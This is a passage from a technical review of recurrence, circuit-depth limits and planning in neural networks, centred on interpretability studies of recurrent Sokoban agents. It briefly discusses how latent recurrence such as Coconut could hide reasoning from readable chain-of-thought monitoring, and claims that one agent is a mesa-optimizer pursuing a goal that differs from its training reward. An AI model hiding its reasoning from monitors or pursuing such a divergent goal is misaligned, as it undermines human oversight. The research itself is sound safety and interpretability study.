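Linear updates can be combined in advance. If one step turns h into 2h + 1 and the next turns the result into 3h − 4, the two together turn h into 6h − 1, which can be worked out without knowing h. A computer can therefore merge a thousand updates in ten rounds, just as with the swaps. This makes models with linear updates fast to train on parallel hardware, but it also means that a thousand of their recurrent steps can be computed in far fewer serial steps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that S4 and Mamba are confined to TC⁰, like transformers, and call the "state" in these models an illusion.

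The proof covers models in which the matrix Aₜ is either the same at every step or diagonal. A diagonal matrix updates each number in the state separately, so it cannot swap two of them, even though a swap is a linear operation. When the researchers let the whole matrix depend on the input, a single-layer linear model learned the swapping task.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues later established how much this kind of change can do. The table shows how deep a circuit of ordinary two-input gates must be to simulate each kind of network on an input of length n, assuming the usual conjectures.

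| Network | Circuit depth | A hard problem it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer or Mamba with fixed depth | about log n | adding up n numbers |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 (richer linear recurrence) | slightly more than log n | multiplying n three-by-three matrices |
| Nonlinear recurrence, about log n digits | about (log n)² | following a path through a sorted graph |
| Nonlinear recurrence, many more digits | more than any power of log n | evaluating any logic circuit |

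For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and (log n)² is 256 to 400. Nonlinear recurrence therefore allows much longer chains of dependent steps, but parallel hardware can't speed it up nearly as much.

To test the theory, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained five kinds of network to decide whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. Each point has at most one outgoing connection, and the connections appear in order, so a recurrent network only has to store the current point and update it when that point's outgoing connection appears. All the networks did well on graphs with up to 100 points, the sizes used in training. On graphs with up to 300 points, the nonlinear recurrent network remained almost perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did much worse.

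This is what the theory predicts, but the theory may not be the whole explanation. Graphs with 300 points are still small enough that a shallow network could in principle handle them. The weaker networks may have learned a method that worked only for the sizes they had seen. The task also requires no planning, because a path without junctions offers no choices.

### Theorems about policies

An agent's task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, and rewards. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve planning in MDPs in general, even though ordinary computers can solve it in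 polynomial time.

Ghugare and colleagues model the policy itself as a Turing machine that reads an n-symbol description of the state and chooses one of two actions. Let t(n) and g(n) be two limits on its running time, where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). For example, t(n) could be n³ and g(n) could be n². In their Policy Hierarchy Theorem, they prove that for some MDP, a policy running in time proportional to t(n) is optimal, while every policy limited to g(n) steps does arbitrarily worse.

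The proof constructs an MDP in which each state is the description of a program followed by padding. The correct action is the opposite of what that program would output on the same input. A correct action earns a reward of 0 and a wrong one earns −R. A policy with enough time can run the program and reverse its answer. A faster policy sometimes receives a state that describes the policy itself, and its answer there is wrong by construction. Because the proof limits the length of the programs, this happens with a fixed probability, so raising R can make the average loss arbitrarily large.

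The Long Horizon Generalization Theorem extends this to tasks with goals. For some MDP, the best fast policy performs as well as the optimal policy on every training task but arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones. The fast policy can store the answers to the training tasks because there are finitely many of them, but the longer tasks require the slower computation.

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde et al., 2026) uses the same kind of construction to show that varying the amount of thinking can save computation. In its MDPs, the policy usually meets easy states and rarely hard ones, and the first symbol of each state shows which kind it is. For large n, an adaptive policy acts perfectly in at most cn + 1 steps on average, where c is a constant. Any perfect policy that spends equal time on all states of the same length needs more than n² steps. If c were 10 and n were 1,000, the adaptive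 policy would need at most about 10,000 steps on average, and the other more than a million.

These theorems aren't specifically about recurrence, because a Turing machine that runs for longer could stand for a looped network, a family of feedforward networks that get larger with n, or a language model that writes out its reasoning. They also don't separate serial from parallel computation. A Turing machine with one tape does one thing at a time, so its running time measures total work, and the theorems don't show that a wide, shallow network would fail. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that circuits would resemble modern networks better. The difficulty of these tasks also doesn't come from planning. In the MDPs behind the Policy Hierarchy Theorem and the theorem of Rusch and colleagues, every episode ends after one action.

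Liu and colleagues prove a result that fits the serial view much better. Their agent sees a circuit of AND and OR gates, the circuit's input, and a separate, simple chain of gates. Its first action commits it to either the circuit or the chain. It then selects gates one by one, and its reward at the end is the depth of the deepest gate it selected, provided that every selected gate outputs 1. To choose well at the start, it has to know the depth of the deepest gate in the circuit that outputs 1, and in the worst case the only known way to find out is to work through the gates in order. Assuming that some polynomial-time problems are inherently serial, no parallel policy can guarantee even 1% of the best possible reward in all such tasks. The first action here does depend on what can follow, but any source of enough serial steps would be sufficient, including a network whose number of layers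 grows with the problem.

### Written reasoning as recurrence

A language model's output becomes part of its next input, so a transformer that writes out its reasoning is a kind of recurrent system. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that the serial computation between one written token and the next is proportional to the number of layers. But each token can build on the previous ones, so the total number of serial steps grows with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 proofs by two groups that writing out reasoning lets transformers compute things they can't compute in a single pass.

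For example, the model can evaluate a logic circuit by writing down the value of one gate at a time. For each new gate, it only has to look up the values of the gates that feed into it, which it has already written, so a fixed number of layers is enough for every step. A circuit with 1,000 gates takes about 1,000 written values. In the ball problem, the model would write the arrangement after each swap, and in the maze it would write the squares whose distances it had just found.

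A written token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the hidden state of DRC(3,3) carries 19,200 numbers from one move to the next. But written text keeps growing and stays available, while a hidden state has a fixed size and the network overwrites it. The model also has to learn which intermediate results to write down. The proofs show that useful text exists, but they don't show that training will lead a model to write it.

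Other designs carry out serial steps without writing text. Coconut, a 2024 method by Hao and colleagues, feeds the network's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each of these "continuous thoughts" adds another pass through the layers, so ten thoughts in a 30-layer network allow a chain of 300 layers. This makes Coconut a recurrent network in the ordinary sense, built from a transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such designs weaken the reason to expect hard reasoning to appear in readable text. They suggest that developers may therefore want to avoid recurrent architectures, though they leave open whether people could learn to interpret continuous thoughts.

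Repeated passes don't always add much serial computation. A diffusion model improves a noisy answer over many steps, sometimes hundreds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside it is confined to TC⁰ and the answer has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model can solve only TC⁰ problems, however many steps it takes. This is because its output approaches the final answer quickly, and further steps only refine it. The theorem doesn't cover answers that grow with the problem, so it may not apply to the diffusion models of Trainin and colleagues, which filled in a path from the target backwards.

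### From worst cases to ordinary planning

The maze looks like a serial problem, but a wider network could solve it in fewer steps. Instead of one number per square, it would store a distance D(x, y) for every pair of squares, and update all of them at once:

D(x, y) ← min over z of ( D(x, z) + D(z, y) )

The method starts with the distances between neighbouring squares in the maze, which has 15 open squares and therefore 225 pairs. The longest path it covers then doubles with every round, from 1 move to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four rounds cover the 12 moves. A long plan therefore doesn't always need a long series of steps, and a feedforward network may look further ahead than its number of layers suggests, as Leela's network appears to do when it handles several future moves in parallel.

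In Sokoban this shortcut quickly becomes impractical because a state includes the positions of the boxes. One player and four boxes can be arranged in 38 million ways on an empty playing area, which gives more than 10¹⁵ pairs of arrangements. Width could still replace depth in principle, but the network would have to be wider than any real network could be. This supports the serial view for problems with many interacting parts.

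However, general Sokoban is also too hard for the theory to apply neatly. It is PSPACE-complete, and most theorists believe that no method can solve such problems with only a polynomial amount of total computation. Liu and colleagues say that the main obstacle for problems this hard is the exponential amount of computation rather than the number of serial steps. Networks that solve most Boxoban levels must therefore be relying on those levels being much easier than the worst case. Liu and colleagues also grant that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximate answer.

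The theorems about circuits concern problems that grow without limit, but the Sokoban boards in the experiments have a fixed size. Current networks are also quite deep by the theorists' measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that one pass through Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, involves a chain of at most 11,662 elementary operations at its maximum input length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this bound, whereas in a recurrent network the chain eventually grows in proportion to the text. A fixed limit of this size could still be enough for many ordinary plans.

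Experiments that hold total computation roughly constant are more informative about practice. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Aggarwal and Welleck in which long chains of reasoning did better on four mathematics benchmarks than majority votes over several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. They also cite work on a simulated humanoid robot, in which a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096. Both results favour serial steps over parallel work, although neither task isolates planning.

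Anokhin and colleagues compared the plans of two recurrent Sokoban agents, one with two layers and one with four. At first, probes could decode more of the player's future movements from the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves and earned almost the same reward. Computing over several moves had apparently made up for having fewer layers. Agents that carried no state between moves were still improving at 16 layers, the most tested, but remained behind the recurrent agents. This fits the serial view, because a four-layer recurrent agent has made 20 layer passes after five moves. But carried state also lets an agent keep a plan instead of working it out again, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra steps alone explain the results.

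Networks with the same number of serial steps don't always perform equally well, so the number of steps can't be all that matters. Rusch and colleagues found that an agent looping through one shared block up to 16 times solved roughly twice as many Boxoban levels as one with 16 separate blocks. Ghugare and colleagues found that repeating a block without gates helped much less than repeating a gated one the same number of times. A network needs enough serial steps to plan, but how well it learns to use them also depends on what each step can compute and whether the steps share their weights.

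## Whether the recurrent Sokoban agent plans or only appears to

DRC agents solve more levels when they have extra time to think. They may be using that time to plan, but the extra ticks might instead only let them extract more features from the current board, or give learned rules more time to converge on a move. Two groups have looked inside trained DRC(3,3) agents to test whether they plan. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps on boards encoded as symbols. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for two billion steps on images with one coloured pixel per square.

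### What the agent does with extra time

Thinking steps help most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. On these levels, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps earlier without thinking steps than with six. In many cases it must have found a better solution while it waited, rather than just avoiding a fatal push in its first few moves, because even without thinking steps the first box took more than six steps on average to reach a target.

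Other results suggest that learned rules also play a part. The number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. The benefit of thinking rose steeply during the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned rules that solved those levels without extra time.

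The agent also seems to give itself extra time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five moves, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of the level removed about 75% of the early ones. The researchers also stopped the agent just before a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

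The agent evidently benefits from the time it spends pacing in cycles. A probe's F1 score for future box pushes rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 at the same stage of levels without a cycle. The evidence that the agent paces in order to gain this time is weaker. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a baseline that always answers yes, so the network probably doesn't represent that it is pacing.

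Pacing could instead be a side effect of an unfinished plan. In one handmade level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps along the right-hand path, then turned round and went left. A four-step cycle loses the agent only 0.4 points, compared with the 10 it gets for finishing a level, so training may not have eliminated such detours. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their ResNet, trained for just as long, almost never paces. But a network without memory that returned to an earlier position would repeat the same cycle forever and lose far more points, so training would have discouraged its cycles much more strongly.

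### Reading future moves from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts that a planner might use. Box Push Direction, as in the first section, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square. Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, if ever. Both depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers could label a board only after the agent had finished playing.

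The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others. Because most squares have the label "never", the probes were scored by macro F1, which gives each of the five possible labels equal weight. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving the activation probes the surrounding three-by-three patch instead of a single square hardly improved them, although it helped the raw-board probes considerably. The network therefore stores the future moves for a square mostly at that square's own position in the grid, in all three layers.

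When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes often contained mistakes, which the network almost always corrected later. The mistakes were more common in the agent's movements than in the boxes' movements. The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 extra ticks, the predictions for both kinds of movement became more accurate.

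Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in their agent. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4% and could predict pushes about 50 steps ahead. A probe for the agent's movements scored 72.3%. During thinking steps, the chains of predicted pushes that began at boxes grew longer.

These results mostly answer the objection about feature extraction. The network does extract more features from the same board when it has more time, but these features include its own later moves, joined into routes. But the probes can't rule out that the network is following learned rules. If a network always pushed boxes along open corridors, a probe could predict many of its pushes from activations that only detected corridors. To test whether the network uses the predicted routes, the researchers had to change those routes in its activations.

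### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally use, and a long one. The routes were for the agent in "Agent-Shortcut" levels and for a box in "Box-Shortcut" levels. They made 25 levels of each type and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection.

They edited the activations at a square by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

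g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" at certain squares on the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the direction leading into the long route at its start, but only until the agent had made that first move. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

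| Layer edited | Agent takes long route: probe weights | Agent takes long route: random weights | Box takes long route: probe weights | Box takes long route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. Probes also showed that it had formed a new plan along that route. The random controls succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely between sets of weights. The box edits in the third layer are the clearest evidence, because random edits there almost never worked.

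Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on ordinary medium levels, using the smallest change that made the probe predict a different move. Edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time on average (first reported as 43.7%). In a more lenient "best-case" test, which counted a success if the agent followed at least one of the three alternative directions, the rate was 82.5% (first reported as 77.8%). They added this test because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have pushed a box against a wall it could never leave. Something in the network evidently blocks such pushes, but it could be either a prediction or a fixed rule.

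Edits to the agent's own directions worked only 20.7% of the time, even in the best-case test. Many of these directions follow from the box routes, since the player has to stand behind a box to push it. But in the level with two equally good paths for the player, a single edit at the first step could make the agent commit to either one.

The agent also revised plans that the researchers had imposed. On an almost empty board, they edited its activations for four steps to send a box along a winding route. The agent followed the route during the edits, but when they stopped, it switched to a path with fewer turns. An agent that only executed whatever route was in its activations would have continued along the winding one.

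Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent after every million of its first 50 million training steps. The copies whose activations predicted future moves better also gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. One would expect this correlation if thinking improved the plan, but many other abilities improve over the same period, so it is weaker evidence than the interventions.

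### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues explain how their DRC(3,3) produces these routes. They examined all 96 channels in its three layers. Each channel is a grid of numbers covering the board, and many of them, which the researchers call path channels, represent future moves directly enough to be read without a probe. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

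The table shows how often editing each channel group changed the agent's choice of move. The researchers ran the intervention tests on 10,000 moves.

| Group | Channels | What they represent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in several directions | not reported |
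| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | the next move | 98.9% |
| Next action across the board | 4 | the next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entities | 8 | mainly targets | not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | unclear | not reported |

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels carried over from earlier moves but kept whatever the network could recompute from the previous observation. Erasing it from all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The agent therefore depends heavily on plans that temporal recurrence carries from move to move.

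Some channels represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two pushes for the same square. If one box has to cross the square to the right and a second box has to cross it downwards later, a long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first. The second push then moves into a short-term channel.

The network builds routes from both ends, using the weights between channels. A box pushed right moves one square to the right, so the plan extension kernels spread activation in a "box right" channel to the next square on the right. They also spread it to the square on the left, because the box may have come from there. Other kernels connect different directions, so that a route can turn. These are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

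In greatly simplified form, the update for rightward pushes is

```
R′(x) = R(x) + a·R(left of x) + b·R(right of x) + t·D(above x)
        − w·[U(x) + D(x) + L(x)] + e(x)
```

where R, D, U and L are the activations for pushes right, down, up and left. The weight a extends a route forwards, b extends it backwards, and t joins a downward push to a rightward one. The weight w makes different directions at the same square suppress each other. The term e(x) comes from the observation and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. The real network has many such channels, and its gates keep the activations within limits.

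In the small position from the first section, box 2 must move three squares to the right to reach the target in the corner. From the observation, the agent starts one piece of the route at the box and another at the square before the target. Both pieces then spread to the square between them, so the agent now represents a push to the right at all three squares.

Now suppose there is a wall on the square just before the target. For illustration, let a and b be 0.5, and let the activation start at 1 at the box and 0 at the middle square, between the box and the wall. We hold the wall at −2 and the square behind the box at 0, and ignore turns and competing directions. The first update changes the middle square to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The second reduces the activation at the box to 0.75, and by the fourth it is negative, so the same weights that extended the route have removed it.

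Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking and demonstrate it on a 20-by-20 level. The network built a route backwards from the target. The route went straight on at a junction, then turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back along this route, and the other branch at the junction grew until it connected with the route from the box. When the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

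They repeated this intervention on moves from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Removing the negative sign prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Backtracking therefore seems to explain most changes to distant parts of a plan, while changes to the next few moves often have other causes, such as the competition between directions.

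To study that competition, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a box with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both appeared at the first tick. The downward direction was slightly stronger at the box and suppressed the other within about two moves, a mechanism the researchers call winner-takes-all. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

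The network then turns the box routes into moves. To push a box down, the player must stand above it, so the agent-movement channels copy the box route shifted up by one square. They also build a path from the player to the box. Four further channels select the next move at the player's square, and pooling copies it across the board for the output layers to use. After each move, the new observation suppresses the part of the route the agent has just completed.

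The researchers found the same general organisation in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights, although the winner-takes-all pattern was clear in most but not all of them. In the main network, this pattern appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps, which fits the rapid rise in the benefit of thinking during the first 70 million steps.

This account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to interrupt work on one box to move another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

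### Whether the agent compares plans

The two groups agree that the agent forms routes and follows them. They differ over whether it evaluates them.

Bush and colleagues infer from changes in the agent's planned routes that it evaluates its plans, predicting their consequences and improving the bad ones. In one handmade level, the agent first planned to push a box down into a corridor, which was the shortest way to a target. That push would have stopped the player from getting behind the box to push it along the corridor, and would also have cut off another box. Within a few ticks, the agent replaced the route with a longer one that worked. In other levels, it first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

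These examples show that plans improve but not why. In the corridor level, the network may have recognised only that the next push along the corridor was impossible. It could have done this by pruning from an obstacle, without predicting anything about the other box. The examples also come from levels that the researchers designed to make planning visible, so they don't show how often such revisions happen.

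In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues found few signs that the agent compares plans. They could not find several plans represented at once, or any values for choosing between them. A probe on the whole board could predict the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent would visit. Probes on single squares did not seem to show the values of different plans. They initially thought the agent's behaviour strongly suggested search, but in the revised version they conclude, with low confidence, that it doesn't search explicitly.

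They also describe a level where the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Bush and colleagues found that their agent could resolve this kind of conflict, so the ability may depend on the level or differ between the agents. But an agent that reliably compared the outcomes of complete plans should not get stuck this way.

The work on path channels changed the evidence by finding two routes for the same box active at the same time and a mechanism that chose between them. An earlier version of the paper described this as learned search with a value function. In the published abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues refer more cautiously to a "planning-like algorithm". In the discussion, they first say that path activations are similar to a value function, in that targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the mechanism selects the stronger route. They later refer to the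 network's "learned value function" without that qualification. In a talk on the same work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function".

In one experiment, researchers gave the network two partly completed routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one because that route's activation arrived more strongly. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. A value function that reflected the reward would have preferred the shorter route in both cases, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, not because it calculates that they are better.

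A procedure that chooses the first route to connect can still be a search. Breadth-first search, a textbook search algorithm, finds the shortest path through a maze this way. The DRC also explores alternatives and abandons those that fail. By the stricter definition used here, though, search requires evaluating each plan's predicted outcome, and the evidence that the DRC does this is weak. It checks whether a route is blocked, but nothing indicates that it estimates how good each open route would be.

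A network can also find a path without considering alternative plans. The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier result from the research that led to the Sokoban work. In a maze without loops, the network marks dead ends as negative and spreads the mark back to the junctions. A junction becomes negative if all the marks that reach it are negative, but positive if any of them is positive. Only the path between the two goals remains. The DRC's pruning resembles this procedure, but the DRC also builds competing routes and has to choose between them when more than one is open.

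Whether the agent plans therefore depends on the definition. It clearly looks ahead, because activations that represent later pushes affect its present move. It also represents a plan that causally affects its behavior, since researchers can read its future box pushes and change them. It nearly meets Sutton and Barto's definition, which requires a model, because its extension kernels encode how a push moves a box and it uses them to choose its moves. This model is incomplete, but the network learned it from reward alone.

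The agent clearly meets two of the three parts of Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, because it forms plans and acts on them. It meets the third, evaluating plans by their predicted consequences, at least in a limited sense, since it extends a route using the effects of pushes and removes the parts that run into obstacles. There is less evidence that it considers how one box's route affects the rest of the level.

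Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that its learned value function differs slightly from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. This claim relies on treating path activations as values. There is good evidence that the network favors connecting boxes to targets, but it is less clear that it optimises anything by comparing outcomes.

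The small position from the first section suggests a way to settle whether the agent evaluates its plans. Pushing box 1 up into the corner takes only one move, so this route should form first, and it is a mistake only because box 2 needs that target. Suppose an agent given this arrangement on a full-sized board forms the upward route and then abandons it. An experimenter could leave box 2 in place but hold the activations for box 2's route at zero, and suppress unrelated activations in a control experiment. If only the first intervention brought the upward route back, the network would have rejected that route because of its effect on the plan for box 2. If the upward route did not return, a rule based directly on the board position would be a more likely explanation.

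Even if the upward route came back, the network might only be assigning each target to the box with the stronger route to it. To show that the agent searches in the strict sense, researchers would need to find activations that track the predicted outcome of each route, such as whether it leaves the level solvable. Swapping those activations between two otherwise equally strong routes should then reverse the agent's choice.

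## How little recurrence is enough

Most of the evidence for planning comes from DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers, runs them three times per move and carries its state from one move to the next. Finding the minimum recurrence needed means removing these features one at a time and checking whether the network still plans.

### One layer, run once per move

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict future box pushes from the activations of a DRC(1,1). They report an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels, while a probe on DRC(3,3) scored 86.4% on hard levels. Elsewhere they report 60% for DRC(1,1) and 84% for DRC(3,3), apparently for the thinking steps at the start of a level. By either measure, DRC(1,1) represents many of its later pushes, but its probe was worse at predicting distant pushes than the DRC(3,3) probe.

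In other respects the small network resembles the large one. During thinking steps, the routes in its activations become longer and more accurate. With this extra time, it places its first three boxes later but its fourth earlier, giving up some quick gains to finish sooner. It also paces in cycles at the start of levels. Adding thinking steps removed about 60% of these cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3), and the researchers infer that more of the small network's cycles are accidental.

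With more thinking steps, DRC(3,3) begins to solve levels with longer solutions. DRC(1,1) also solves more levels, but their solutions are, on average, no longer than those of the other levels it solves. Slowness alone can't explain this, because a layer that extends a route by one square per pass should eventually complete a route of any length. DRC(1,1) may lack the memory for longer routes. Its single layer has 32 channels, whereas *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identified 59 channels for routes in DRC(3,3), including separate ones for near and distant moves.

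The evidence for DRC(1,1) is also less complete. Taufeeque and colleagues report no interventions on it, so they show that it represents future moves but not that it uses those representations to choose its actions. Its training was unstable in their replication, so another network of the same design might behave differently.

### The same network without its memory

Guez and colleagues filtered the medium levels with a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every move. It still solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. After a reset, there is no old memory for the gates to keep, and the recurrent inputs are all zero. This leaves a feedforward network with two convolutional layers in the encoder, one gated convolutional layer, and a layer of 256 units that takes input from the whole board before the output.

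Such a network has almost no capacity to work out a plan step by step. Each convolution combines only nearby squares, and the layer that covers the whole board does so in a single step. The network may look a short way ahead, but it could hardly build a 30-move solution push by push. Most of its success must come from rules that it applies to the current board before each move.

A high solve rate on unfiltered levels is therefore weak evidence of planning, and several of the experiments below include solve rates only for those levels.

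### Stacking layers or repeating them

DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times each per move, DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once each, so all three make nine layer passes. Guez and colleagues compared them on unfiltered levels. DRC(1,9) performed worst, while DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended with similar performance. When they trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) on medium levels, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly but solved 94% after a billion steps, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

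Stacking layers gives DRC(9,1) an advantage over DRC(1,9) that is unrelated to the order of computation. Each layer has its own weights and memory, so DRC(9,1) has nine times as many recurrent weights and keeps nine times as many numbers in memory between moves.

Bush and colleagues trained both of the extreme designs for 100 million steps and looked for plans inside them.

| Agent | Unseen unfiltered levels solved | Additional medium levels solved with five thinking steps |
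|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Probes could read future moves of the boxes and the player from both agents, and the predictions improved during thinking steps. In DRC(9,1), the box routes appeared reliably only in layers six to eight, and the player's movements only in the last two. This agent needed more moves to form a plan than DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3), probably because each of its layers updates its memory only once per move, while the single layer of DRC(1,9) does so nine times.

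DRC(1,9) solved hardly any more levels when given five thinking steps, even though these added 45 passes through its layer. Like DRC(1,1), it seems to be limited by something other than computation time.

Interventions worked on both agents. In DRC(1,9), edits to the player's route were very successful. Edits to box routes were somewhat less successful but still worked much better than random edits. This is the best causal evidence for planning with a single recurrent layer, and DRC(1,9) has no more weights than DRC(1,1). In DRC(9,1), the researchers had to make the edits four times as strong. Edits to box routes worked better in layer six than in layer eight, although the probes were more accurate in layer eight. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents its box plan in several layers but changes it in only one, and that the last layers work out the player's moves.

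DRC(9,1) has no internal ticks, so a network doesn't need to process the same observation repeatedly to plan. Carrying a state between moves may be enough.

### Carried state at a fixed computing budget

Anokhin and colleagues tested carried state by itself, without internal ticks. They describe the work per move as

W ≈ L · E · C(d)

where L is the number of layers, E is the number of units side by side in each layer, and C(d) is the cost of one unit of width d. Because each layer runs only once per move, agents with the same budget also have roughly the same number of weights in these layers, which removes one of the problems with comparing DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9).

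At the smallest budget, two arrangements use the same four units of width 64, placed either side by side or one after another. Placing them one after another raised the average return from 7.7 to 9.2 in agents with carried state, and from −8.9 to 3.7 in agents that had to start again at every move. Serial steps within a move therefore helped both kinds of agent, but the gain was about eight times as large in those without carried state.

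The solve rates below are for unfiltered test levels after 50 million training steps. For each number of layers, they come from the unit arrangement with the best return.

| Layers | Smallest budget, state carried | Smallest budget, no carried state | Largest budget, state carried | Largest budget, no carried state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
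| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Agents with carried state needed only two to four layers for the best results, while agents without it needed eight or more. Carried state had the largest effect in one-layer agents. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so agents don't need memory to track unseen objects. The carried state must therefore help by preserving the results of earlier computation.

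Those results need not come from planning. A one-layer agent without carried state has little information about distant parts of the board when it processes each square. Carrying the state lets information spread further with every move, which would help an agent whether it planned or followed rules.

The 3.2% and 4.6% are far below the 95% that a memoryless DRC(1,1) solved in the control, but the networks process the board differently. The DRC flattens its grid, so each of its 256 units has a separate weight for every square and can relate any part of the board to any other. The agents of Anokhin and colleagues instead pool information over the board. They also trained for only 50 million steps, and Guez and colleagues don't report how long their filtering agent trained. How much a network can do without recurrence evidently depends on its output layers and training as well as its memory.

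The best agents with carried state did very well with little training. At the largest budget, even the one-layer agent solved slightly more test levels than Thinker, which has a learned model, did after the same number of training steps. But this agent was minimal only in depth, since its four units of width 512 gave it 2,048 memory channels per square, compared with 96 in DRC(3,3). Width also mattered at the smallest budget, where an agent with a single unit of width 128 had a return of 7.8, compared with 5.7 for one with twelve units of width 32.

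More layers eventually made the agents with carried state worse. At the largest budget, the 16-layer agent solved fewer levels with carried state than without it. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that training may be part of the reason, since error signals have to pass back through many moves as well as many layers. The best number of layers with recurrence therefore depends on how well such agents can be trained, and may be lower than it would be if training were not a limit.

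Probes could at first decode more of the player's future path from the eight-layer agent than from the one-layer agent. The one-layer agent narrowed this gap over the next moves but didn't close it, although the two agents solved similar shares of test levels. In the earlier comparison, the two-layer agent caught up more fully with the four-layer agent. So a single layer can make up for much of its lack of depth by computing over several moves, but two layers do this better.

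The same pattern appeared in language modelling. Anokhin and colleagues trained transformers on about a billion tokens of web text. In the recurrent version, they fed the final layer's output for one token into the first layer for the next. At the smaller budget, two recurrent layers reached a validation loss of about 3.51, which is like choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. The ordinary transformer needed 16 layers to reach a comparable loss. The recurrent version also needed a few changes to keep training stable, so the carried state is not the only difference. The result shows that carried state can replace layers outside Sokoban, but the experiment tested next-token prediction rather than planning.

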